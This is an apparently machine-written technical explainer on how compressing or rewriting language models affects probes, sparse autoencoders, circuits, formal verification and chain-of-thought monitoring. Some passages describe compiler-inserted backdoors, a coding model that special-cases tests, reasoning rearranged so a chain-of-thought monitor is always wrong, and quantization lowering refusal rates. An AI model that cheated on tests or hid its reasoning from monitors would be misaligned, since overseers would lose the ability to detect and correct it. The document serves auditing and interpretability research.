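# How quantization, pruning, distillation, merging and compilation affect the interpretability and verifiability of AI models

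## What it means for a changed model to behave the same

A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic steps whose constants, called weights, come from training. Large language models produce text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. They have billions of weights, so running them at the precision used in training takes a lot of memory and time, and developers and hosting companies change a model before they serve it. They round its weights, delete some of them, train a smaller model to imitate it, or translate it into faster code for a particular chip.

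Safety researchers mostly study the original model. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) describes how researchers base analyses and safety audits on the internals of a full-precision model, but someone then deploys a quantized copy that may no longer work the same way internally. Outsiders may not know which version they are querying. *Broken on Arrival*, a 2026 study of non-functional quantized models in public registries, cites an audit that found output-based checks unreliable when a provider swaps in a quantized model.

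The usual argument for applying an audit to the served version of a model is that the audited and served versions behave the same. Whether this argument works depends on what "the same" means and on whether the audit was about behaviour.

### Five ways to change a model

Quantization stores a model's numbers, or computes with them, using fewer bits. Round-to-nearest, the simplest method, picks a scale s for a group of weights and replaces each weight w with s × round(w/s), so a 4-bit weight can take only sixteen values. GPTQ and AWQ, two widely used methods, use sample text to reduce rounding's effect on the model's outputs.

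Pruning sets some weights to zero or removes whole components, such as layers. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights. In *UNICOMP* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026), a comparison of compression methods, the pruned models lose half their weights.

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of an existing one, the teacher. The student usually has fewer weights, and their values are learned in its own training. Developers often prune a model and then train what remains, using the original as the teacher.

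Merging combines the weights of several models into one model. The simplest method is to average each weight across the models, which makes sense only if they have the same architecture and, usually, a common ancestor. A merged model has several parents, so "the same behaviour" has to mean behaving like each parent on that parent's own task.

Compilation translates a model into optimized code for particular hardware. The compiler turns the model into a graph of operations, fuses neighbouring operations and generates machine code. *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the compiler replaces (0.1x + 0.3 − 0.1)/√1.0 with 0.1x + 0.2. The two expressions are mathematically equal, but a computer rounds after every operation, so a different sequence of operations can change the last digits of the result.

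Any of these counts as a behaviour-preserving transformation if the final outputs stay the same, or nearly the same, by a stated measure.

### The tools that have to survive

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. A network's activations are the numbers it computes for a given input, including these vectors.

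A linear probe is a classifier that takes a model's activations as input. Given an activation vector h, it computes w·h + b and predicts that a property is present (for example, that the user's request is an attack) if the result is above zero. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples. A working probe shows that an outside classifier can recover the information from the activations, but not that the model uses it. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) make this point repeatedly about their own results in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*.

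A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a dictionary, learned without labels, that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a very large set. The SAE that Duan uses for Google's small model Gemma-2-2B has 16,384 features. People can often tell what a feature stands for by reading the texts on which it is active.

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a particular task. Researchers look for one by switching components off, or by replacing their activations with those from another input, and checking whether the model can still do the task.

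Many models write a chain of thought before their answer, and a monitor (a person or another model) reads it for signs of misbehaviour. Monitorability is how well the monitor can predict properties of the model's behaviour. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) describes several ways to test it. In one, the experimenter alters the prompt to change the model's behaviour and checks whether the monitor can infer the matching change in the reasoning. In another, the experimenter uses problems whose solution requires a named theorem and checks whether the monitor can find evidence of that theorem.

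A verifier tries to prove a precise statement about a network for every input the statement covers, for example that changing each pixel of a given image by at most ε never changes the label. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved actually holds. A sound verifier may still run out of time or fail to decide whether a property holds.

A transformation can reduce what an auditor's probes can detect, disrupt the structure of a model's features and circuits, make its behavior harder to monitor, or make a proof about the model invalid or impractical.

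### Grades of sameness

Chen, Peng and colleagues define three levels of equivalence between an original classifier M and its compiled version C. People working with language models commonly use a fourth, weaker level.

| Grade | Condition | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Equal outputs | M(x) = C(x) for every input x | Proof, or a test of every input if there are few enough |
| Equal decisions | M and C rank the same option first for every input x | Same as above |
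| Equal tested decisions | M and C rank the same option first for every x in a finite sample | Run both models on the sample |
| Similar average scores | C's average benchmark score is close to M's | Run both models on the benchmark and compare two numbers |

For a language model, M(x) is a list of probabilities, one for each possible next token, and the decision is the most probable token. Each grade implies those below it if the tests use the same inputs, but no grade implies the one above it.

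Requiring a changed model to make the same decisions, rather than produce the same outputs, allows it to lose information that the original outputs contained. A toy example adapted from Ravulapalli and Chadha shows this. Let Z be a hidden label, 0 or 1, and suppose a model gives its two options the scores 0 and Z − 2. It always picks the first option, but anyone who reads the second score can work out Z exactly. Replacing the second score with a constant −2 changes no decision on any input, but it removes all information about Z from the scores.

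Outputs are rarely strictly equal in practice, even when nobody has deliberately altered the model. *IMMACULATE* (2026), a framework for auditing what providers serve, compares next-token probabilities with those of a full-precision reference. It uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. For a LLaMA3 model, this distance exceeded 0.1 in 0.017% of cases with ordinary 16-bit execution and in 1.7% with quantized 8-bit execution.

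Compiled models tend to make the same decisions as the originals on tested inputs. Chen, Peng and colleagues ran 100 random test images through each of three image classifiers before and after compilation. The labels always agreed, although the underlying scores never matched exactly. A hundred images is a small sample of the possible inputs, and the same researchers went on to build models that pass this kind of check but misbehave on chosen inputs once compiled.

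### Why compressed language models pass on averages

Unlike compiled classifiers, compressed language models usually don't make all the same decisions as the original model. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, to 4 bits. Average accuracy over six benchmarks fell by only 0.43 percentage points, but given identical preceding text, the model's top token changed at 8.3% of positions in a set of school mathematics problems and at 12.7% in Wikipedia text.

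Quantized models are held to the low standard of a similar average score mostly because stricter tests are impossible to run or certain to fail. Nobody can run every possible prompt, rounding changes the numbers by design, and at 4 bits the model's decisions differ from the original's on almost any sample of reasonable size. An average score is also inexpensive to measure and lets buyers compare unrelated models. According to von Rad and colleagues, much of the compression literature relies on multiple-choice questions about knowledge. Their summary score divides the compressed model's accuracy by the original's on each benchmark and averages the ratios. LLaMA-3.1-8B, quantized to 4 bits with AWQ, keeps a ratio of 1.00 on knowledge, but its score on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 drops from 30.2 to 22.0.

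Average accuracy hides changes in a model's individual answers because the changes cancel out. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) counted "flips", answers that go from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Across six quantization schemes and seven tasks, accuracy moved by no more than about 2 points while flips reached 13.6%. Quantization errors correct wrong answers about as often as they spoil right ones because models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so a small disturbance changes those more easily. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model quantized to 4 bits, 5.0% of the originally correct answers on the MMLU knowledge test changed, compared with 13.2% of the incorrect ones, and a fair share of the incorrect answers that changed became correct.

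Perplexity, the other common measure, has the same weakness. It measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each, and its compressed copy gives them 0.25 and 1.0, both have a perplexity of 2. One consequence, according to the title of Duan's paper, is that perplexity can stay stable while SAE features are damaged.

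Dutta and colleagues distinguish capability metrics, such as accuracy and perplexity, which measure how good a model is, from distance metrics, which measure how far it has moved from the original. A compressed model is meant to stand in for a particular original, so distance is the natural thing to measure. They concede that accuracy may be enough for someone whose use closely matches the benchmark.

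In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) measured 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies of 19 open models. The share of positions at which the top token changed was close to the average total variation distance, with a median ratio of 1.05, so a distance of 0.05 means roughly one changed token in twenty. On computer code, the ratio fell below one for two models. Most published reports give the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, and the same divergence can mean up to four times as many changed tokens for one model and text as for another. Felicio also distinguishes changed tokens from changed answers, since a different token early on may change the rest of the response or may be a synonym.

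The choice of which behaviours to average also matters. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format, on models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while the rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. The worst case was a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model quantized with GPTQ, whose quality score rose by 8.5 points while its refusal rate fell by 68 percentage points. All nine used formats below roughly 5 bits. Language models graded the answers, but a second, stronger grader did not change any of the nine verdicts. A team that checked only text quality would have approved all nine models, although a test of refusals would have revealed the change.

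### Reasoning models and the final answer

Here, a model's behaviour means its final answer, or its action if the model works as an agent. It does not include any reasoning the model writes out. A reader who treats the reasoning as part of the product could reasonably include it, but then training a model to write less would change its behaviour by definition. Excluding the reasoning makes it possible to ask how the text changes when the answers stay the same. Developers who shorten reasoning also mostly judge the result by its answers.

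Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, set out how the two can come apart. Write X for the prompt, Z for the chain of thought and O for the output. The probability of an output is an average over all the chains of thought that the model might write:

π(O | X) = E_Z [ π(O | X, Z) ]

Two models can give the same answers equally often but pair them with very different reasoning. Suppose that, on some prompt, a coding model writes "fix the bug" half the time and fixes it, and otherwise writes "special-case the tests" and cheats. A retrained version could still cheat half the time, but write "fix the bug" when it cheats and "special-case the tests" when it fixes the bug. The distribution of its code would be the same as before, but a monitor that reads the reasoning and had been right every time would now be wrong every time. Anwar and colleagues call this a private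 code.

Chains of thought seem more likely to lose monitorability in ordinary ways than in exotic ones. On one account, a chain of thought is an intermediate representation that training shapes to produce a rewarded output, and a monitor later uses it for another purpose. Training does not select for details that only the monitor needs. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the model's actual reasoning. Monitoring requires only that, whenever a harmful action depends on reasoning, the incriminating part appears in a form the monitor can read.

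### The same function by different steps

Suppose a transformation did achieve the top grade, equal outputs on every input. Probes, features and circuits could still fail to carry over, because they concern how a model computes its output. Two very short programs make the point:

- Program A: return x + 1.
- Program B: set y = x + 2, then return y − 1.

Suppose program A computes x + 1, while program B computes x + 2 and then subtracts 1. They return the same output for every number, but they compute it differently. Given 5, both return 6, but only program B produces 7 as an intermediate value. An investigator who had found "x + 2" inside program B would not find it in program A, and could not have discovered this difference by testing inputs against outputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) uses this pair to distinguish two notions of a function. A and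 B are the same function if a function is a set of pairs of arguments and values, but they are arguably different functions if a function is a rule for getting from argument to value.

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of ways to compare networks, notes that two models can produce the same outputs with different activations. If their outputs differ, though, their activations must also differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference.

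*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw exactly the same picture of a skull. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so a single picture shows everything the network does. One network came from an open-ended evolutionary search, and the other was trained by ordinary gradient descent to reproduce the first one's picture. The paper plots every hidden neuron of both networks as an image. The evolved network kept different aspects of the skull picture largely separate, while the trained one scattered pieces of the same concept and tangled them with others, so a map of one network's neurons would be of little use for the other.

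These are toy networks, and the second learned from scratch to match an output, which is much more like distillation than rounding. A quantized model starts from the original's weights and stays close to them. But in the rounded Qwen3-32B, the vector from which the model computes its next-token scores pointed about 12 degrees away from the original's on average. How much a transformation disturbs the internals therefore needs to be measured case by case.

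### Frozen tools, refitted tools and three kinds of loss

The measurement can use a frozen tool or a refitted one. A frozen tool is a probe, dictionary or monitor fitted on the original model and applied unchanged to the transformed one. A refitted tool is trained again on the transformed model. *ApexQuant* (2026), which introduces a quantization method, reports both tests for image encoders. A new classifier trained at each precision measures what is still decodable, and the original classifier measures whether the encoder still produces the representation that this classifier learned to use. An auditor who ships a probe with a model depends on the frozen result, while someone who wants to know whether the model still carries the information needs the refitted one.

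If the frozen tool fails and the refitted one works, the tool was merely misaligned. Suppose a transformation rotates every activation h to Qh and adjusts the later weights to compensate. The old probe now computes w·(Qh), which is meaningless. A new probe with weights Qw computes (Qw)·(Qh), which equals the original output, w·h. *NeuroFilter* (2026), which uses linear probes to filter attacks on the privacy of AI agents, found its probes largely robust to the level of quantization but less so to further training of the model. It recommends retraining the probes after such training because this takes little compute.

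In the second kind of loss, the information is gone. If a harmful request and a harmless one produce different activations, but rounding maps both to the same vector, no tool that works on that vector can tell the requests apart. A chain of thought loses information in a similar way when the model no longer writes down a step.

Information loss is hard to establish from a failed probe, because even a refitted probe may have had too few examples, or the information may persist in a form that no linear classifier can use. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared a frozen probe with one refitted at each checkpoint during further training, which is not one of the five transformations but raises the same difficulty. The accuracy of the two probes changed differently as training went on. Such a gap suggests that the frozen probe no longer fits the model, but some information may also have been lost. Duan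 cites earlier work in which SAEs trained on identical data with different random seeds learned substantially different features, so a refitted SAE can differ from the old one even if the model has not changed.

Proofs are affected in a third way, because an existing proof may no longer apply or a new one may be harder to obtain. A proof covers only the network that the verifier analysed, with its particular weights and arithmetic. If the weights change, the proof still holds for the original model but may not hold for the new one. Equal outputs would help here, unlike with probes, because a statement about outputs that holds for one model holds for any other with the same outputs. The arithmetic must also match. For example, on a chip that caps every number at 127, program A adds 1 to 126 and returns 127, while program B adds 2, has the result capped from 128 to 127, then subtracts 1 and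 returns 126.

Two programs that always return the same output can take different amounts of time to verify, because verifiers work through the steps of a computation. Many verifiers track the range that each intermediate value can take. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, a program that returns x has an output range of 0 to 1. A program that computes 2x and then subtracts x returns the same output, but a simple verifier puts 2x between 0 and 2, subtracts a value between 0 and 1 without accounting for the fact that it is the same x, and gets a range of −1 to 2. This verifier can prove that the first program never returns more than 1, but proving the same about the second requires a more careful and slower method.

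## Exact rewritings that leave the output unchanged

The weights of every trained transformer can be changed in many ways that leave its outputs exactly the same. These include reordering neurons, rescaling neurons and rotating the residual stream. Compression software already rotates models before compressing them. Because the function stays the same, these rewritings can be used to test how changed internals affect an interpretability tool when no information is lost. The equalities below hold in exact arithmetic.

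### Reordering and rescaling neurons

Each transformer layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. A simple MLP multiplies its input x by a matrix W₁, applies a nonlinear function σ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix W₂:

y = W₂ σ(W₁x)

The numbers in σ(W₁x) are the activations of the hidden neurons. Each neuron's input weights are a row of W₁, and its output weights are a column of W₂.

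Swapping two rows of W₁ and the matching two columns of W₂ makes two neurons trade places. The output is a sum over neurons, so it does not change. For any permutation matrix P,

(W₂Pᵀ) σ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀP σ(W₁x) = W₂ σ(W₁x)

The first step works because σ treats each number separately. An MLP with n neurons can therefore have its neurons in n! different orders.

The scaling symmetry depends on σ. ReLU, a common choice, returns z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, so ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. Multiplying a neuron's input weights by 10 and dividing its output weights by 10 therefore makes its activation ten times larger but leaves its contribution to y unchanged. Llama models use a gated MLP, which multiplies σ(W_gate x) by W_up x, element by element. W_up x doesn't pass through a nonlinearity, so multiplying a row of W_up by any nonzero number leaves y unchanged if the matching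 column of W₂ is divided by the same number.

These two changes do little harm to a neuron-level analysis. A circuit diagram that names neuron 512 needs that neuron's new number, and an alarm that goes off when an activation exceeds 4 may need a threshold of 40.

### Rotating the residual stream

An orthogonal matrix R satisfies RᵀR = I. Multiplying by R rotates (and possibly reflects) vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. To rotate a model, replace every residual-stream vector h by Rh and adjust each matrix that touches the stream:

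| Part of the model | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector for a token | e | Re |
| Matrix that reads from the stream | W_in | W_in Rᵀ |
| Matrix that writes to the stream | W_out | R W_out |
| Matrix that produces next-token scores | W_head | W_head Rᵀ |

If we leave normalization aside for now, a block that receives Rh computes (W_in Rᵀ)(Rh) = W_in h, the same numbers as before, so its attention or MLP computation gives the same result z. The block then adds R W_out z to the stream, which becomes Rh + R W_out z = R(h + W_out z), the rotated version of the original stream. The same happens in every block, and the last matrix cancels the rotation. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) proved this in *SliceGPT* and named the property computational invariance.

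Normalization complicates the argument. Before a block reads the stream, most recent models apply RMSNorm, which divides h by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate i by a learned scale γᵢ. Rotation doesn't change the divisor, because Rh is as long as h. But the scales are a problem, because doubling coordinate 1 and then rotating is different from rotating and then doubling coordinate 1. To fix this, we can multiply column i of each matrix that reads the normalized vector by γᵢ and set the scales to 1. This "folding" does not change the function, and afterwards the rotation is exact. An arbitrary invertible matrix can't replace R because it would change the length of h and therefore the divisor, which is why *DOTResize* (2025) needs extra steps to use one.

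LayerNorm, the older alternative, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so it treats the direction (1, 1, …, 1) differently from the others. SliceGPT moves this subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream, so the coordinates of each vector already average zero before the normalization step.

Tests on real hardware agree with the algebra. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) rotated a trained 200-million-parameter model whose normalization had a single scale for all coordinates. Its loss changed very little from a baseline of about 3.02, and by less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirmed that a compensated rotation preserves the function to within about 10⁻¹⁴, and that leaving out the compensation changes it.

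### Why compression methods rotate models

The choice of coordinate system for a transformer's residual stream does not change the function the model computes, but it does change the effects of rounding or deleting coordinates. A well-chosen rotation can therefore make either operation less damaging.

SliceGPT runs sample text through the model to pick a rotation that puts as much of the activations' variation as possible into the first coordinates, then deletes the last ones. With this method, deleting 25% of the coordinates raised the perplexity of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 3.32 to 4.60. All of this loss comes from the deletion, since the rotation alone leaves the output unchanged. An earlier attempt removed the columns with the smallest norm without rotating first, and perplexity rose into the thousands after a few columns. Different blocks need different rotations, so SliceGPT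 inserts a small conversion matrix between them.

Activations are hard to round because a few residual-stream coordinates take values far larger than the rest, and a rounding grid wide enough for them is too coarse for the others. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates the activations with a Hadamard matrix, whose entries all have the same magnitude, so that each large value spreads over many coordinates. In two dimensions, (8, 0) becomes roughly (5.7, 5.7). *SpinQuant* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) learns the rotation instead. It describes the outliers by kurtosis, which measures how heavy a distribution's tails are and equals 3 for a bell curve. Kurtosis exceeded 200 in many layers of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model and fell to about 3 after a random rotation.

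Liu and colleagues also made 100 randomly rotated versions of this model and rounded each version's weights and activations to 4 bits. All 100 computed the same function before rounding, but afterwards the best had an average accuracy 13 percentage points higher than the worst. Two exactly equivalent models can therefore stop being equivalent after the next transformation.

Rotation remains in use. *PrismQuant* (2026) folds one shared rotation of the residual stream into the weights, and *TopK-Guided* (2026) uses rotated weights in all its experiments on skipping small activations. An auditor may not notice that a model has been rotated, because a single shared rotation keeps the shapes of the weight matrices and a probe trained before the rotation still runs without an error message.

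### What happens to a probe

Suppose a model's activation for some input is h = (3, 1), and a probe with weights w = (1, 0) reads it. The score is 1×3 + 0×1 = 3. Now rotate the stream by 90 degrees:

R = [[0, −1], [1, 0]], so Rh = (−1, 3)

The frozen probe gives 1×(−1) + 0×3 = −1. If positive scores mean "attack", its classification has flipped even though the model's behaviour is unchanged. Using the rotated probe Rw = (0, 1) restores the original score of 3.

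This repair works for any linear probe and any input. It needs no labelled data, and it reproduces the old probe's mistakes along with its successes. Without it, the frozen probe computes w·(Rh) = (Rᵀw)·h, so it reads the original activation along Rᵀw instead of w. If R is random and the stream has 4,096 coordinates, these two directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine typically around 1/√4096, or 0.016.

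A sparse autoencoder fitted to the residual stream can be repaired in the same way, by multiplying its encoder by Rᵀ and rotating each dictionary entry by R. The same features are then active on the same inputs. Rotation can still break tools that look at individual coordinates. After a 45-degree rotation, the probe (1, 0) becomes (0.71, 0.71), and neither coordinate alone carries the signal. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) makes the same distinction for the coordinates inside an autoencoder, where rotation may harm a probe restricted to a few coordinates but not one with access to all of them.

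#### When the rotation is unknown

An auditor who has the weights of both models can calculate R, because each token's starting vector e in the original becomes Re in the rotated model. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens and the stream only a few thousand coordinates, so there are more than enough equations to solve for R. If the original model used LayerNorm, the auditor must first subtract the mean from each of its starting vectors. If the weights have been rounded, the calculated R will be approximate.

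If the weights are unavailable, the auditor can estimate the orthogonal matrix R from activations alone. The auditor runs both models on the same text, collects pairs of vectors h and h′, and finds the R that minimizes the total squared distance between Rh and h′. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which has a direct solution. The auditor sums the matrices h′hᵀ, takes the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ of the sum, and sets R = UVᵀ. The sample must contain at least as many linearly independent vectors as the stream has coordinates, or part of R will remain undetermined.

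*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) applied this method to a harder case, nine copies of the 70-million-parameter language model Pythia-70m trained from different random seeds. An autoencoder fitted to one copy reconstructed another copy's activations worse than a constant guess would. After a Procrustes fit on a single batch of text, the same autoencoder explained 85 to 99% of the variance, within 2.5 percentage points of its result on the copy it was fitted to.

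That is encouraging for frozen tools, but McCann also makes a stronger claim that needs more support, that the copies compute the same function in randomly rotated coordinates. Separately trained models do not have identical outputs. The dictionaries fitted to different Pythia copies also had matching entries with an average cosine above 0.9. This would be surprising if a random rotation separated the copies, because the closest of 16,000 random directions to any given direction in 512 dimensions usually has a cosine of about 0.2 with it. The experiments come from one independent researcher and cover only models with up to 70 million parameters.

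Some tools work without the rotation R. An auditor can describe each activation by its similarity to the activations for a fixed set of reference inputs, an approach that *Relative Representations* (2024) analyses. Rotation does not change these similarities, since (Ra)·(Rh) = a·h, but the auditor has to build the probe on them from the start. If the probe was built another way and R is unavailable, the auditor has to collect labelled examples and refit it.

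These methods work because a rotation is a simple, reversible change. Cryptographic theory also allows changes that preserve a model's function but hide its structure from any inspector with realistic computing power.

### Why circuits made of neurons survive

Rotations that are harmless in the residual stream would change the output if applied to an MLP's hidden layer, because rotating before ReLU can give a different result from rotating after it. In the earlier example of (3, 1), ReLU changes nothing, and rotating afterwards gives (−1, 3). Rotating first also gives (−1, 3), but ReLU then turns this into (0, 3). No later matrix can restore the lost first coordinate for every input.

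Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which invertible matrices applied before a common nonlinearity can be replaced by a matrix applied after it. For ReLU these are exactly the reorderings combined with positive scalings, and for the sigmoid function only reorderings. In an experiment on a small image classifier, they transformed the inputs to one layer's ReLUs, froze the network up to that point and retrained the rest. Accuracy recovered much better after a random reordering and scaling than after a random rotation.

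Rotating the residual stream by R leaves every MLP neuron's activation unchanged on every input, because each matrix that reads from the stream cancels R before the nonlinearity acts. The rotation also preserves the direct connections between neurons. If one neuron writes along a vector u and a later one reads along v, the strength of their connection is v·u, which equals (Rv)·(Ru). A circuit description in terms of MLP neurons therefore stays correct without changes, but a description in residual-stream coordinates does not.

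This matters because neurons can be useful for describing circuits, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on a subject–verb agreement task, in which the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" and not "is". They ranked components by estimated influence, kept the top ones and replaced the rest with their average values. Circuits built from MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from the MLP's output coordinates, which belong to the residual stream. With a better ranking method, about 200 neurons reproduced the model's preference almost perfectly. They suggest that the neuron circuits are smaller because an elementwise nonlinearity gives each hidden neuron a special status that output coordinates lack.

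In a second test, the chat version of the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. An automatic search found 257 influential neurons, from which the researchers picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Adjusting any of the groups except "state" changed the model's top answer. Picking neurons by hand makes this circuit look simpler than it is, and Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They did not test rotated models, but for an exact rotation the result follows from the algebra.

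Where a tool reads the neurons also matters. QuaRot inserts a further Hadamard rotation after the MLP's nonlinearity and cancels it in the next matrix. The hidden neurons still exist before this rotation, but just after it each one is spread across many coordinates. The coordinates inside an attention head are less fixed than MLP neurons. No nonlinearity acts on the individual coordinates of a head's value vectors (the information it passes between tokens), so each head allows its own changes of coordinates, as the survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) sets out. Both QuaRot and SpinQuant make such changes, which leave the attention pattern (how strongly each token draws on the others) the same.

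### Does the residual stream have preferred coordinates?

Elhage and colleagues found that a typical layer of their model had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280 in the residual stream, although in theory no coordinate there should be special. Rotating the finished model barely affected its loss, so the model did not depend on the outliers. The researchers then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the stream and the layers' computations. It learned just as well, and the outliers appeared in the coordinates the layers used but not in those of the stream.

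They suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so its updates depend on the choice of coordinates. To test this, Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model once with Adam and once with stochastic gradient descent, which has no preferred coordinates. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near zero with stochastic gradient descent. *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (2026) isolates the effect in a smaller problem. Reordering coordinates and flipping their signs did not change what Adam learned, but a general rotation changed the fitted matrix by about a third of its size.

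A finding such as "coordinate 417 is always large" is thus real, but it mostly reflects how the model was trained. A rotation can erase it without changing the model's function, and QuaRot is designed to do this. Findings about directions defined by the model's weights hold up better under rotation. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes the residual stream relative to the direction of the model's current prediction, which rotates along with the stream.

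The choice of coordinates can affect interpretability where a nonlinearity acts on them. Godfrey and colleagues counted the units in image networks that responded to a single recognisable concept. In a standard ResNet-50, the count fell as they rotated the activations away from the individual neurons. It did not fall in a version without a ReLU at that point, and it rose in ConvNeXt, which also has no ReLU there. Before rotation, both of these networks had far fewer interpretable units than the standard ResNet-50.

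### Removing normalization to make analysis easier

Some rewritings slightly change a model's function to make the model easier to analyze. Folding removes most of LayerNorm but leaves the division by the vector's size. This division complicates direct logit attribution, a method that splits a next-token score into contributions from each component. The score would be a plain sum without the division. Because removing one component also changes the divisor for all the others, analysts usually treat the divisor as fixed.

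In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) actually fixed the divisor, replacing it with its average over a batch of text. They did this in all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Replacing every divisor at once ruined the model, so they changed one normalization at a time and fine-tuned in between, for 300 to 800 steps in all. Compared with models fine-tuned equally long without the change, loss on held-out web text rose by between 0.014 and 0.067, which raises perplexity (the exponential of loss) by roughly 1 to 7%. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap.

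In the original GPT-2 Small, direct logit attribution's estimates of attention heads' effects were off by 49% of the average effect size, but they had no error in the version without LayerNorm. Attribution patching, a fast way to estimate the effect of swapping one activation for another, was no more accurate without LayerNorm, although researchers had often blamed LayerNorm for its errors.

But the exact attributions describe the new model, whose internals differ from the old one's. GPT-2 Medium has a few "confidence neurons" that adjust the confidence of its predictions through LayerNorm's division. Disabling them raises the original model's loss but has no effect on the new one, so an analyst who studied only the new model would conclude that they do nothing. The new model is also overconfident, with the entropy of its predictions, a measure of their uncertainty, falling from 2.86 to 2.53.

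Judging a rewriting by typical text can also miss rare failures, as the largest model, GPT-2 XL, shows. On the Pile, a varied collection of text, its median loss rose only from 1.01 to 1.09, but its mean loss rose from 2.44 to 130 because of extreme errors on a very small number of samples. When Baroni and colleagues filtered out sequences containing tokens absent from the fine-tuning text, such as certain control characters, the mean fell to 2.40, against 2.37 for the original model.

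## Quantization and what can be read from activations

Unlike the exact rewritings above, rounding a model's weights changes the numbers that every later layer computes. How much this harms a probe or an SAE depends on how large the error is compared with the signal the tool reads, and on whether the error acts like random noise or deletes part of the signal.

### Rounding a row of weights

Round-to-nearest quantization replaces each weight w with ŵ = s × round(w/s). At b bits, Duan gives each row of a weight matrix (the weights that produce one output number) its own step size:

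s = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

At 4 bits the divisor is 7. Take this row of five weights:

w = (0.70, −0.33, 0.14, 0.14, 0.04)

The largest weight is 0.70, so s = 0.10. Dividing by s and rounding gives 7, −3, 1, 1 and 0, so the rounded row is ŵ = (0.70, −0.30, 0.10, 0.10, 0). At 8 bits the step would be 0.70/127, or about 0.0055, and rounding would change no weight by more than 0.003. Each bit removed roughly doubles the step. One large weight makes rounding coarser for the whole row. If the first weight were 7.0, the step would be 1.0 and the other four weights would all round to zero.

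The same weight errors change the output by different amounts for different inputs, so the activation error varies from token to token. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), the row's output falls from 0.69 to 0.60. For (1, 1, 1, −1, 1), it falls only from 0.41 to 0.40, because the errors in the third and fourth weights cancel.

These errors enter the residual stream, so a vector h becomes h + δ. Later blocks process the altered stream and add their own errors. The score of a linear probe with weights p shifts by p·δ. An SAE computes a similar score for each feature and sets the feature to zero if the score is too low, so rounding can strengthen a feature, weaken it, or switch it on or off. The same shift matters more for weaker features, since a shift of 1 is small for a feature that reaches 50 but large for one that never exceeds 2.

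### Better rounding, and rounding the activations

GPTQ and AWQ use their sample text in different ways. GPTQ rounds weights one after another and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate. In the row above, rounding the third weight from 0.14 to 0.10 loses 0.04. If the third and fourth inputs rise and fall together in the sample text, GPTQ can add this 0.04 to the fourth weight, raising it from 0.14 to 0.18, which rounds to 0.20. The two weights then sum to 0.30, compared with 0.28 originally and 0.20 under plain rounding.

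AWQ reduces rounding error in weights that multiply large activations. If the third input is usually large, AWQ can double the third weight from 0.14 to 0.28 and halve its input, which leaves the output unchanged before rounding. The doubled weight rounds to 0.30, equivalent to an original weight of 0.15, so the error is 0.01 instead of 0.04. *When Flat Minima Fail* (2026), a study of how well models tolerate rounding at different points in training, uses plain rounding because GPTQ and AWQ correct some of the error it measures.

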